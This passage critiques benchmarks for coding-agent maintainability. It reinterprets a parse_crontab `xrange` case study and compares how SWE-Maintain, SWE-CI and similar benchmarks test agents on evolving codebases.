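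Pan and colleagues describe an episode from parse_crontab, a library that works out when scheduled jobs should run. The first task was to make part of it work under Python 3, which renamed the function `xrange` to `range`. The developers defined `xrange` as another name for `range`, so the old name still worked throughout the file. Claude Code, running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, replaced `xrange` with `range` where the task needed it. Both versions passed the tests for the first two tasks. By the third task, the file also contained newer code, taken from the project's real history, that used `xrange`. That name was undefined in the agent's version, and 8 of the 10 tests failed.

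Pan and colleagues conclude that the agent had fixed only the symptoms, but the failure shows that its patch didn't fit the developers' later work, not that the patch was hard to maintain. The newer code used `xrange` because the developers' fix had kept that name available. If the project had adopted the agent's version, whoever wrote the newer code would have had to use `range` or would have seen the error at once. Replacing the old name is also a normal way to update Python code.

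About 26% of the inherited failures in SWE-Maintain involve missing names or functions called incorrectly, and some of these may be mismatches of the same kind. These failures do not explain the whole effect, because agents still solved the new task 4.4 percentage points less often when they started from their own code and the inherited failures consisted only of wrong results.

Each benchmark reduces the problem but has a drawback. In SWE-CI, the architect writes new requirements for whatever code the agent has produced, so the sequence of changes can vary, but the agents can read the target tests and learn which names to use. Deng and colleagues put essential names and formats into their task descriptions, which average 1,348 words, far more than a developer would normally receive. Orlanski and colleagues don't use recorded history. They test a program only through its commands or web interface,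 so the agent can organize the code as it likes. However, the agent doesn't start from an existing codebase, whereas most maintenance consists of changing software that someone else designed.

Even when a benchmark lets agents choose their own design, it still tests them on only one sequence of requests. Pan and colleagues found that an agent's earlier change was more likely to help with the next task if it had touched the functions that the developers' next patch would modify. For each standard deviation increase in this overlap, the odds that the agent would solve a task from its own code after failing it from the developers' code were 2.2 times higher. The agent could not have known which functions the next patch would modify, and a different next request might have favored a different earlier change. A fairer test of maintainability would therefore try several possible next tasks on the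 same agent patch and average the results.
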